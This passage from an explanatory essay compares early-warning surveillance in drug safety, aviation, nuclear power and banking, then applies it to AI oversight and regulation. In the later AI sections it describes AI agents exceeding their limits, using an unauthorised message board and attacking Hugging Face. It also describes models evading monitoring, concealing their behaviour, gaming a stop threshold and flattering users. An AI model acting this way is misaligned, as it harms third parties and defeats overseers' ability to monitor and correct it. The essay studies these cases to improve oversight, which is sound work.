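| All other drugs | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |

Liver failure appears in 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the other drugs' reports, a ratio of 4. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives the usual thresholds for a signal as at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far a count is from what chance would produce. If the new drug were like the others, 0.5% of its 500 reports, or 2.5, would mention liver failure. The actual count is 10, so chi-squared is about (10 − 2.5)² ÷ 2.5 = 22.5,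 and the drug meets all three thresholds.

A computer can repeat this for every combination of drug and reaction, without anyone first suspecting liver failure. But a signal is only a reason to investigate, and *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* treats such ratios as hypotheses, not as measures of risk or proof of cause. A signal can also disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. If a news story prompts 1,500 more people to report that the new drug made them feel sick, liver failure makes up only 10 of 2,000 reports, or 0.5%, and the ratio drops to 1 even though the ten patients still have liver failure.

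Spontaneous reports work best for unusual harms. Thalidomide caused limb defects that are normally so rare that doctors noticed the cluster. Heart attacks are common, so few doctors would blame one on a painkiller. It took a clinical trial to establish that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

Safety problems with drugs are often discovered after approval. In 2017, Downing and colleagues reported on 222 new drugs that US regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), problems after approval led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to a drug's first such action was 4.2 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of how treatments move from animal studies to patients, cites this finding and adds that drugs approved by a faster route were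 3.5 times as likely to get a boxed warning later.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 had later safety actions, after a median of 2.2 years. Its count includes any new entry in the label's warnings section, so the 69% is not comparable with the 32%. Neither figure is the share of drugs with an unknown hazard, because some new warnings concern side effects that researchers saw in trials but underrated.

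### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

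The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish pilots, so it asked NASA, which cannot, to run an incident reporting system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days escapes a fine or suspension if the breach was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. Staff then remove anything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original.

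ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts concern hazards that an inspector with a checklist would miss. One alert in 2023 was about pavement markings at Los Angeles airport that could confuse pilots. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that the X painted there was hard to see in bad weather. It agreed to enlarge and move the X. Another alert that year was about a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart that gave different directions for the same holding pattern. Someone checking either chart alone might not have noticed the problem.

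NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 rule that limits conversation in the cockpit at critical times. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The number of reports does not measure safety either, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on it. For example, reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

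ASRS can report a hazard but has no authority to fix it. In January and April 1993, its staff warned the FAA about the danger of flying behind a Boeing 757, whose wake (the spinning air behind it) could flip a smaller plane. Eight people had died in such an accident in Montana in December 1992. The FAA did not issue a nationwide directive to controllers until 22 December 1993, a week after five more people died in a crash at Santa Ana, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Had Data on Jet Wake Dangers in ’91*. An FAA official said neither crash would have happened if the pilots had stayed above the leading plane's path, as they are taught to do. A federal review, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says FAA May Have Lagged on 757 Wake Peril* (1994), concluded that the agency may have lacked procedures for acting on such concerns in time.

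Confidentiality also limited what investigators could learn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Warned Years Ago of 757 Turbulence Danger*, the ASRS reports did not give the aircraft type, so staff could only infer from other clues that 13 of them involved 757s. The type was clear in 33 British reports.

The widely believed first explanation, that the 757 made an unusually strong wake, was probably wrong too. NTSB's *Safety Issues Related to Wake Vortex Encounters During Visual Approach to Landing* (1994), by the US accident investigators, found little technical evidence that the wake was much stronger than the plane's weight implied. The investigators were concerned about the FAA's weight classes, which put a 13,000-pound business jet in the same class as a 255,000-pound 757. The standard gap within that class was three nautical miles, which was too short for the smaller jet.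 The earlier reports had pointed to a real hazard, but finding its cause took a separate investigation.

### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

Core damage is too rare to study by waiting for it, so the NRC studies events that could have led to it. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio without damaging the core. An expert group recommended such studies in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979.

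A precursor is an event or fault that brings a plant measurably closer to core damage. Analysts enter what actually failed into the plant's risk model and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In the earlier example of a plant with a diesel generator and a spare, the chance of core damage after losing outside power is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. If the diesel generator then fails, the chance rises to 1 in 10. The NRC counts an event or fault as a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and calls it "significant" if the chance is at least 1 in 1,000.

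The programme gives a rare count of what risk models leave out. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) covers precursors from fiscal years 1993 to 2004. In about 26% of them, the plant's own risk assessment had not explicitly included the initial event or the kind of failure. At the LaSalle plant in Illinois, for example, sealant that workers injected into a water tunnel fouled the cooling systems. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, ice formed on a water intake's screens while a backup pump was out of action.

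The 26% overstates the number of separate omissions, because Reyes counted each affected reactor separately. Of the 43 cases listed, 11 involved cracks in the same kind of nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel. Reyes also cautioned that a missing failure does not necessarily need to be added to the model. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar figure, 30%, for the NRC's own models between 2000 and 2010. The two figures come from the same programme and overlapping years, so the second adds little independent support.

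NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* reports that 27% of precursors between 2003 and 2012 involved conditions that had lasted at least ten years, and 42% of those dated from the plant's construction. At the Byron plant in Illinois in January 2012, an electrical failure exposed a design flaw that kept emergency power from reaching the safety equipment automatically. Operators found the problem and restored power in eight minutes, and the NRC sent a bulletin about the flaw to the industry that July. The agency checked the accepted standard for risk assessment against that year's events and found no inadequacy. So these hazards seem to have been missing from particular plants' models rather than unknown to the profession.

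More recent results suggest that the industry has learned from these events. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, and found no new ways for components to fail. But in 2024 analysts set aside 141 of 165 event reports at the first screening, using criteria based on what they already considered risky, so a new hazard could look unimportant.

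### What surveillance depends on

These systems work because similar events happen often and people usually survive them. Ten reports of liver failure can be enough for a signal, and a crew that narrowly misses a mountain can describe how it happened. Where events are fewer, investigators have to learn more from each one, which is why the NRC concentrates on a few detailed analyses. Two of the 74 recent precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

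People also need a reason to report. Aviation protects those who report, while nuclear operators have a legal duty to do so. A duty works better when somebody can check compliance, as the NRC does through inspections. One of the ten precursors in 2024 had no event report from the plant, and the NRC learned of it through an inspection finding.

Finally, the reports have to reach someone who can act on them. The NRC can order plants to make inspections, whereas ASRS depended on the FAA to act. An AI developer can change its own model within hours, but it also has a reason to explain away a bad report, because it may lose customers by making the change.

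### AI incident databases and reporting duties

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, relies mostly on news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers such stories automatically. Both are skewed towards events that journalists find interesting. A chatbot that insults a customer may be more likely to make the news than a program that wrongly rejects 500 loan applications, especially if the applicants never learn that software made the decision. Failures inside companies seldom appear unless someone discloses them.

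Incident databases are poor evidence of how common a harm is. If entries about chatbots double in a year, people may be using chatbots twice as much, or reporters may have become more interested. The databases are much better for finding hazards, because a single well-described case is enough for another company to add the hazard to its risk register and design a test for it.

Laws now require developers to report some incidents themselves. Since January 2026, California has given them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

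California's definition of a reportable incident matters more than its deadline. It covers deaths or injuries from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this last kind resembles a nuclear precursor, because it counts even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would not have counted, and it is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have.

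Faster reporting would have made little difference to the break-in. OpenAI published a statement the day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within the limit that New York will impose. A report would have been useful in late June, when staff traced an alert to the agents' message board. A duty to report near misses like that one would give other developers a chance to check their own tests. It would also produce many more reports, so a regulator would need analysts to read them, as NASA has.

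Developers may report less if each report could lead to a fine. Following the FAA's approach to pilots, regulators could waive penalties for prompt reports of accidental breaches but keep them for concealment. A pilot who reports a mistake risks little beyond embarrassment, but this approach might work less well for companies, which may fear lawsuits and lost customers even if the regulator forgives them.

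### Finding unforeseen uses

A developer can also look for patterns in the conversations people have with its model. Reading them directly would invade users' privacy, and no staff could read millions a day. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that relies mostly on AI models to find these patterns. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. The system discards groups with too few users, and staff see only the remaining groups.

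Deriving the categories from the conversations can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. Each conversation looked acceptable alone, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all.

The privacy protections limit what the system can find. If it discards groups of fewer than 100 people, staff will not see a dangerous use by 40 people. A summary may also name the topic but omit the problem. For example, "advice about a relationship" describes both a helpful conversation and one in which the model encourages someone to cut off a worried friend. A developer also cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines.

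The drug regulators' ratio would be easy to add. If 150 of 100,000 complaints (0.15%) about an old model mention that it agrees with everything, and 60 of 10,000 complaints (0.6%) about its successor do, the ratio is 4 and staff should investigate. Software could calculate this ratio for every word or topic in the complaints, without a list of expected faults. This method would undercount harms that users enjoy, such as flattery, so staff would also need to compare samples of conversations.

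### Which AI hazards give early warning

Small, frequent and visible failures are the easiest to learn from. The table gives a judgement for several hazards, based on the conditions that made surveillance work elsewhere.

| Hazard | Small events first? | What could hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and bad advice | Yes, in large numbers | Many users like being flattered and do not complain |
| Emotional dependence | Yes, but slowly | Loneliness has many other causes, much as heart attacks do |
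| Agents exceeding their limits | Yes, so far | Nobody reads the agents' messages, or staff treat each event as harmless |
| Cybercrime with AI's help | Yes | Victims rarely know whether the attacker used AI |
| Failure of a model that many companies rely on | Sometimes, as short outages | An outage reveals the dependence but not a shared security flaw |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Perhaps a few failed attempts | Failures may leave no trace, and the first success could kill thousands |
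| A model that deliberately conceals its behaviour | Perhaps only in earlier, weaker models | The model itself |

Even when a hazard has early warnings, developers may have little time to act on them. The drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues took a median of 4.2 years to show their first serious problem, far longer than a developer may keep one AI model in use. Heavy use partly makes up for this by exposing rare flaws sooner. But behavior that was harmless in one model can be dangerous in the next. An agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment is a precursor, for example, but the next version may succeed on its first attempt.

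Concealment is the hardest case because a fall in reports may mean that training made the model more honest or that it made the model better at hiding. Suppose staff see 30 attempts to evade monitoring with one model and three with the next. To help tell which happened, they can plant violations, for example by having people imitate a misbehaving agent, and measure what share the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 90% of them, a real drop in attempts is more likely, though a capable model may hide better than the people imitating it.

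A clean record is weak evidence of safety for hazards that may give no small warnings. A hazard that causes a disaster once every ten years on average, with no smaller incidents beforehand, has about a 74% chance of causing no incidents in its first three years.

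## Acting on a warning and limiting harm from an unnamed hazard

OpenAI staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluations continued. Noticing a hazard does little good unless someone who can stop the work hears about it. To protect against hazards that nobody notices, organisations also need safeguards such as a cap on the damage any failure can do.

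### Banks that acted early

In November 2007, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States asked senior managers at 11 of the largest banks and securities firms how their risk management had worked in the mortgage crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports that managers at some firms took their concerns to the chief executive or chief risk officer as early as the summer of 2006. Those firms had up to a year to sell or hedge their riskiest holdings while doing so was still cheap. At other firms, top managers did not discuss the problem until 2007, when it was already becoming hard to fix.

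Some firms lost time because each layer of management delayed or distorted the news on its way up. In others, one division saw lending standards slipping while another, unaware, kept buying the loans. Firms that avoided large losses shared such knowledge between divisions. For example, some used what their consumer lending staff knew about defaults to limit their holdings of mortgage securities.

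Risk managers at the weaker firms had less contact with the people running the business, though the supervisors did not find that these managers lacked independence. An AI developer therefore can't solve the problem just by moving its safety staff to a separate department. Hearing the warning was not always enough, because some firms recognised the risks and accepted them. At some of the firms with larger losses, business units may have freely exceeded the limits on their balance sheets.

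The supervisors already knew which firms had lost the most when they asked the firms about their practices, so they may have credited good management for results that were partly luck. Their review also ended in December 2007, before the worst of the crisis, and they called it an interim assessment.

### Independent challenge at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs robotic space missions, lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one because of a mix-up between English and metric units. According to Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, the staff responsible for catching such errors had concentrated on quality-control checklists. JPL then hired the engineer Gentry Lee to change how it managed risk. The main problem he faced was overconfidence among JPL's engineers, many of whom had never failed at anything in their professional lives.

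JPL has a board of independent technical experts who challenge each project's engineers on their designs and risk estimates. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) describes meetings in which the experts "tear each other apart". The board also decides how much spare money and time each part of a project needs. An extension of an earlier mission might need a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked even on Earth might need 50% to 75%. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that could not meet their reserve requirements.

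These reserves protect against problems nobody has named, because the board only has to judge how unfamiliar a component is. An AI developer could set its testing time the same way. If it normally tests a model for four weeks, a 20% reserve would add about six days for a minor update, and a 75% reserve would add three weeks for a model trained by a new method.

JPL's board needs to meet only once or twice a year, because the laws of nature its engineers deal with do not change. An AI developer is more like an investment bank, because its risks can change within weeks. JP Morgan Private Bank placed risk managers beside the people making investments and had them report both to the business's executives and to an independent risk department. Kaplan and Mikes warn that such risk managers can "go native" and start helping to make deals they should be questioning. The second reporting line makes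 them answerable to someone outside the business.

It is hard to tell how much any of this helps. Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk management had lasted at least five years and had the support of top managers, so their cases leave out programmes that failed early. They acknowledged in 2016 that academic studies had not yet confirmed whether or how risk management adds value.

### Advice for novel risks

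Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020), in *Novel Risks*, argue that routine risk management often prevents companies from recognising risks that nobody has envisaged. They recommend setting up teams and procedures in advance to deal with unexpected events. In a later article for managers, they advise companies to start by looking for anomalies and to appoint "chief worry officers". When an anomaly looks serious, a company can send in a critical incident team or give local staff the authority to deal with it.

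The article's novel risks include more than unknown hazards. NC State's summary of it, *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, also includes risks on an unprecedented scale and risks that seem too improbable to plan for, which people have usually thought of but underestimated. The advice therefore suits most of the ways a list of hazards can fail.

For AI agents, giving local staff authority is probably the better of the two responses. A team that takes a day to assemble is too slow for agents that can break into a company overnight, whereas an engineer on call can stop a run within minutes. A central team is more useful afterwards, to compare that run with others and decide whether to stop those too.

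The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but there does not seem to be any study comparing companies that adopted it with similar companies that did not. The evidence for it comes mostly from disasters. Kaplan and Mikes studied many man-made disasters and write that they repeatedly found decision-makers had failed to act on warning signs. But we can't tell from disasters alone how often a warning deserves action.

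### How many false alarms to accept

A simple sum gives a starting point. Suppose that stopping an evaluation for a day costs $200,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that ignoring a real problem would cost $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds:

cost of stopping ÷ harm avoided = $200,000 ÷ $50 million = 0.4%, or 1 in 250

A manager who stopped 100 evaluations and was wrong 99 times would spend $20 million to avoid a $50 million loss. People tend to remember the 99 false alarms, which is one reason to write down the rule for stopping before the first alarm.

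The answer changes if the manager counts only the company's own losses. If outsiders bear $48 million of the harm, the company saves $2 million by stopping, and the threshold rises to 10%. Hugging Face suffered the attack but had no say in whether OpenAI's evaluations should continue after the alert of 27 June.

The sum also assumes that staff keep checking alarms carefully. After 99 false ones they may stop, which would make each alarm less useful. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing an activity limits this problem because it covers only the most serious alarms. But someone has to decide which alarms are that serious, and an unfamiliar hazard may set off only a minor one.

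### A limit that ignores risk ratings

Under risk-weighted rules, the capital a bank must hold depends on how risky each of its assets is supposed to be. Government bonds might have a weight of 0% and business loans 100%, so the bonds add nothing to the requirement. A leverage limit compares capital with everything the bank owns, regardless of these weights.

The table shows the bank from the earlier stress-test example, with $8 billion of capital, and a second bank that has borrowed another $150 billion to buy AAA-rated mortgage securities. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

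| | Risk weight | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Government bonds | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| AAA mortgage securities | 20% | – | 150 |
| Business loans | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| **Total assets** | | **100** | **250** |
| Risk-weighted assets | | 50 | 80 |
| Capital | | 8 | 8 |
| Capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | | 16% | 10% |
| Capital ÷ total assets (leverage ratio) | | 8% | 3.2% |

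If the rules require capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, both banks pass easily, and the second could buy another $100 billion of the securities. Yet a 5.3% fall in the price of the securities it already holds would wipe out its capital.

A leverage limit of 4% would make the second bank sell $50 billion of assets or raise another $2 billion of capital. The regulator would not need to know that the ratings were wrong, or whether the loss would come from unpaid mortgages, rising interest rates or a rush to sell. But the level of the limit matters, because the second bank would just meet the 3% international minimum that regulators adopted after the crisis.

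Ratings can also drift. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reproduces a chart by Haldane in which the average risk weight at a sample of international banks fell from just over 70% in 1994 to about 40% in 2011. The institute concludes that banks accumulated assets with low weights, and that the rules therefore missed most of their risk.

### Which measure identified the banks that failed

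*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared risk-weighted capital ratios with leverage ratios at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they went into resolution (an official process for winding up or rescuing a bank) or needed government intervention. Risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. Leverage ratios did differ significantly, and were on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the failed banks. The simplest measure, the stock-market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets, explained about ten times as much of the difference between failed and surviving banks as the most complex measure.

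The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 US banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. One possible reason is that small banks are simpler, so their risks are easier to rate. The other is that US banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. For example, if the first bank in the table swapped all its government bonds for speculative loans, its leverage ratio would stay at 8%, but its risk-weighted ratio would fall from 16% to about 9%.

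This second explanation also weakens the evidence from the large banks. Most countries did not limit leverage before the crisis, so few of those banks had a reason to manipulate the leverage ratio, and it might predict less well once regulators enforce it. The 37 failures all came from a single crisis, so they are far from 37 independent tests. An earlier study by Estrella and colleagues of US bank failures around 1990 found that the two ratios predicted failure equally well over periods of less than two years, and that the risk-weighted one did better over longer periods.

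An article on VoxEU, an economics website, objects instead that the crisis worsened because supervisors failed to detect problems and act promptly, not because of the technical details of capital rules. This seems right about UBS, whose supervisor conceded that it had missed the danger. But a fixed limit is most useful when supervisors are slow, because it applies before anyone has noticed a problem.

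A leverage limit still relies on someone counting all the assets. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms had set up investment vehicles that did not appear on their balance sheets, then took the assets back during the crisis to protect their reputations. A limit on the balance sheet would not have counted those assets until the firms took them back, which was too late.

The evidence best supports using both measures, since each covers a weakness in the other. It also suggests using simple measures when there are few past failures to learn from. Haldane and Madouros fitted models to random samples of US banks and used them to predict failures among the rest. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than assuming every bank had the same chance of failing. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single indicator of how much cash and easily sold assets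 a bank held. AI developers have far fewer serious incidents to learn from.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges also use a safeguard that does not depend on the cause of the trouble. After US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, exchanges agreed to stop all trading after a large enough fall. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day and again if it falls by 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% rule had been in place for years when Covid-19 spread in March 2020, and it stopped trading four times that month without having to be changed for a pandemic.

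Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen on those days without the halts, so we can't tell how much the halts helped. Halts can also backfire. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a short halt at 5% and closure at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which may have made the falls faster.

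AI developers could face a version of this problem if they automatically stop agents whose activity passes a set level. A capable model might learn to keep its activity just below that level, so developers would do better to vary the level and not reveal it in training.

### Limits on AI models and agents

Developers can limit an agent's exposure regardless of its test results, much as a leverage limit restricts a bank's borrowing. They can cap how many agents run at once, how long they run, how much money they can spend and which outside systems they can reach. The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence that this would help, since activity dropped when many of the agents' runs ended at once. A shorter time limit on every run might have reduced the harm even if nobody knew what the agents were doing.

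Such a limit can fail, as it did in the same incident, where the agents were less isolated than OpenAI had intended. A developer has to check its barriers, for example by paying people to try to get out of the test environment. Staff must also act when a barrier fails, because a limit does not help if they ignore it, as some banks ignored their balance-sheet limits.

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small group first. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 during the first week. Releasing the model to all 500 million ChatGPT users would harm about 50,000 people, while releasing it to 1% of them would harm about 500. But the developer gains little if it studies the wrong thing during the trial, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. A trial of a week or two would also miss emotional dependence, which takes longer to develop.

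Rollback, or restoring the previous version, worked for GPT-4o because the old version still existed and most of the effects were reversible. Restoring a system without finding the cause is riskier. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt the server that its agents had overloaded and resumed the evaluations, days before the Hugging Face attack.

Someone also needs the authority to order a pause. OpenAI used this authority when it delayed Astra's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November 2026 that his company had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. These two pauses show that companies can stop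 when competitors do not, but both concerned hazards that the companies already tracked.

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive outlines a law for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models.

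Some ways of acting on a warning depend on a list of named risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Embedded evaluators can go further because they sit with the staff and may hear about a strange result before anyone has categorized it. They could also notice what a company leaves out of its own reports. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission, in a September essay, that in Anthropic's reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

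Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Under Amodei's proposal, they would check that a company's safeguards work as described, but the government would have the power to block a release. A warning would therefore have to go from the evaluator to an official, then through a formal procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. That could work for a release planned weeks ahead. It would be too slow to stop agents already attacking another company, so an evaluator would also need a direct line to someone at the developer who can stop a run. Evaluators could also come to share the company's outlook, as risk managers at a bank can, especially if the company pays them or controls their access.

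A waiting period gives hazards time to appear. Suppose testers using a new model would find a certain flaw once every 30 days on average. They would have about a 37% chance of seeing it within 14 days, 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait inadequate, and it probably would be for a flaw like this one. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first note on the agents' earliest message board and the attack.

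The wait is based on the assumption that the main danger is an unsafe model helping to build a stronger one. It would not stop a company from selling the model on the first day, so it would do little about flattery or dependence. It also helps only if somebody studies the model in the meantime.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the proposals would slow AI progress. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. The six-week delay in training would delay it by only two or three days, because research continues while training waits. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The figures measure how much progress slows, not how many hazards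 people would find. He supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and also wants a pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

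The concern about fixed costs is reasonable. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion and half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million. But Amodei's proposal is for frontier companies, and a law can exempt the rest, as New York's does by applying only to large developers. The drawback of an exemption is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note. Anthropic has a commercial motive to support rules that make its competitors wait as long as it does, but such rules might still be needed, because a company that waits alone loses ground. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

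Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives a company a reason to search for hazards beyond those in the rules, because the company can owe damages for a harm that no regulator had thought of. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new rules, and does not want compliance with them to protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

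Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of the damage, so liability gives it reason to spend only about a tenth of what the danger would justify. Victims also have to prove which model harmed them, and they can sue only after the harm has happened.
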